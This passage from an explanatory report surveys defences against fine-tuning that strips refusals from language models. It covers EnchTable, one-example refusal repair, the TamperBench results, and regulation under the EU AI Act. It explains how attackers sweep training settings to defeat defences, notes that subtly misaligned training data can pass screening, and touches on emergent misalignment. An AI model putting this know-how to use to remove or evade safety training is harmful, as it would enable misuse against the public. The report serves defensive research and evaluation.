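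3. Scale the vector to a tenth of the length of the change that the customer's fine-tuning made.
4. In each layer, calculate a score s for how much the vector's main directions overlap with those of the customer's change, multiply the vector by e⁻ˢ, and add it to the customised weights.

A layer with no overlap gets the whole scaled vector, and a layer with a score of 1 gets 37% of it. The table shows results for three specialised models built on Llama 3 8B, where Wu and colleagues edited only feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. The last two columns are for a plain safety vector, added without the linear training or the scaling by layer.

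| Speciality | Unsafe answers: before | EnchTable | Task score: before | EnchTable | Plain vector: unsafe answers | Plain vector: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 64.4% | 2.0% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 4.2% | 44.3% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 23.3% | 61.7% |

The medical row matters most to the hospital. A plain safety vector made that model less safe and worse at medicine, whereas EnchTable removed nearly all the unsafe answers with no measurable loss in medical performance. EnchTable was less effective on a model built on Mistral 7B, where unsafe answers fell from 64.8% to 15.0%. On a model customised with an adapter and harmless code, SafeLoRA left slightly fewer unsafe answers than EnchTable (2.7% against 5.1%) but was slightly worse at the task. EnchTable requires harmful fine-tuning only once per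 architecture, and this fits on a single 80 GB processor. After that, applying the safety vector to each customised model takes only arithmetic. The main results include no test of over-refusal, which could easily increase because the vector is made from the opposite of compliance.

### Repair from a single example

In January 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues reported in *Safety at One Shot* that training on one more example can undo the damage. They wrote refusals to 256 harmful requests and used an algorithm to select the refusal that best restored the original model's behaviour without changing the new skill. The algorithm selected a refusal to explain how to get around security checks. They then trained the damaged model on that example alone, ten times.

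The repair worked even on models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. That fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful requests Llama 3 8B answered from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the repair lowered it to zero. The repair also lowered the share from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral 7B, both slightly below their levels before the harmful fine-tuning. This kind of repair restores roughly the safety a model originally had, which was weak in Mistral's case.

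Their explanation is that all refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction. In Llama 3, the 20 strongest components of the gradient from a single refusal accounted for 92% of its squared norm, and its main directions largely matched those of the average gradient over all 256 refusals. The choice of example still mattered. Llama 2 answered almost no harmful requests after training on a general refusal, but answered 16.4% of them after training on a refusal about malware. Adding more examples improved safety only slightly and made the models worse at their tasks.

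Zhang and colleagues also compared defences from all three stages on Llama 2 7B, after fine-tuning it on harmless database queries:

| Method | When it acts | Harmful requests answered | Task score | Extra processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 65 minutes |
| Lisa (alternates the task with safety data) | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 12 minutes |
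| BackdoorAlign (ties refusals to a secret prefix) | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 13 minutes |
| ConstrainedSFT (limits change to the first words) | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 15 minutes |
| Antidote (deletes harmful weights) | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 2 minutes |
| DirectionAlign (resets some weights) | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 80 minutes |
| One-example repair | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 1 minute |

The one-example repair had the best result in every column, but its inventors ran the comparison, and this was an easy case with no harmful data. The main tests don't measure over-refusal or show whether the repair would reverse emergent misalignment. The repaired model can't have been refusing everything, though, because ratings of its conversation hardly changed. Still, the repair takes a minute of processor time, so the hospital has little reason not to try it on a copy of its model and test the result.

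### What a host can do that the owner of released weights can't

A provider that hosts fine-tuning keeps the weights, so it can apply any of these defences even if the customer doesn't want them. It can screen the data, test the finished model, repair it, refuse to serve it, and cut the customer off if misuse appears later. Akram and colleagues point out that data filters miss paraphrased or concealed examples, and that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a provider from inspecting the data at all. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Testing the finished model is therefore more important than screening the data, and the tests should include ordinary questions as well as harmful requests.

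A developer that has published its weights has none of these options, because it can't see the data, test the fine-tuned model or refuse to fine-tune the model. The hospital wants a safe model and can still apply GradShield or EnchTable to its own copy. But the developer can't make anyone else do so, and its only protection against people who don't is the defences it built in before release.

### TamperBench

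Before 2026 it was hard to tell how good those built-in defences were, because each paper used its own attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) runs the same tests on them. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, six use harmful data, and one disturbs the model's activations while it runs.

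Hossain and colleagues measure harm with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They measure ability with 560 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model and kind of tampering, the software tries 40 training settings and keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, a model could count as dangerous even if tampering had ruined its general abilities. When they removed the limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

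Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and a few tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are no better protected. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores.

The defences differed mostly in how much they reduced the model's general ability. Among the published versions of Llama 3 8B, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from ignoring the required answer format. CRL trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. It preserved the model's ability and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning (0.26 against 0.35), but made no real difference against deliberate attacks.

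Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR again did best on Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering the average score under deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models. On the two models that already followed instructions, Booster, CRL and two other defences changed the average score by no more than 0.04. CTRL and T-Vaccine did worst overall, because they cut the Llama models' accuracy to 7 to 9% and still left average scores of at least 0.70.

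### Why a defence looks stronger in its own paper

Papers on these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the best defence withstood several hundred steps in outside tests. Several published defences have failed such tests.

One reason is that a defence's inventors usually test it against a few fixed attacks, while an attacker can keep adjusting the settings and needs to succeed only once. If each of 40 settings independently had a 5% chance of getting past a defence, an attacker who tried them all would succeed 87% of the time. Another reason is that many defences were built for weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned Booster against it, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack,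 no version of Booster or TAR they tried brought the score below 0.82.

TamperBench doesn't include Patcher. Patcher's own evaluation covers unfamiliar data and much longer attacks than most evaluations do, but its main results use one learning rate. Until someone searches for settings that defeat it, those results are promising but don't justify releasing a dangerous model.

### Should developers release weights?

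Much of what this field knows came from models with open weights. Because researchers could inspect and retrain these models, they could trace refusals to particular components and discover that unlearned knowledge comes back. Microsoft was able to make its Chichewa model because Google published Gemma's weights. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patients' letters on its own machines, keep using the model after its provider retires it, and fix faults without asking permission.

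The argument against releasing a model's weights is that release can't be undone. A developer that later discovers a weakness can fix its hosted model but not the copies people have downloaded. Hossain and colleagues note that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, and that leading developers have warned that their closed models may be approaching dangerous levels of capability. Evidence from TamperBench suggests that a motivated user can turn off an open-weight model's refusals.

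How much that matters depends on what the model can do without its refusals. The benefits of releasing a small model that drafts letters easily outweigh the harm. But if a model could give real help with a biological weapon, no current refusal training would justify releasing it, and the developer would have to make sure it lacked the knowledge to help. Filtering the pretraining data is the most durable known way to do that, though TamperBench hasn't tested it.

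### Who answers for a modified model in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For most models, the new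 provider is then responsible only for the modification. The Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules since 2 August 2026.

The hospital is far below the threshold. For a given model, training compute grows with the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about 5 trillion, while three passes over the hospital's letters come to 6 million. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute, so someone who did that and published the result would be unlikely to count as the model's provider under this indicative test. Other duties, such as those for high-risk AI systems, apply regardless of the threshold.
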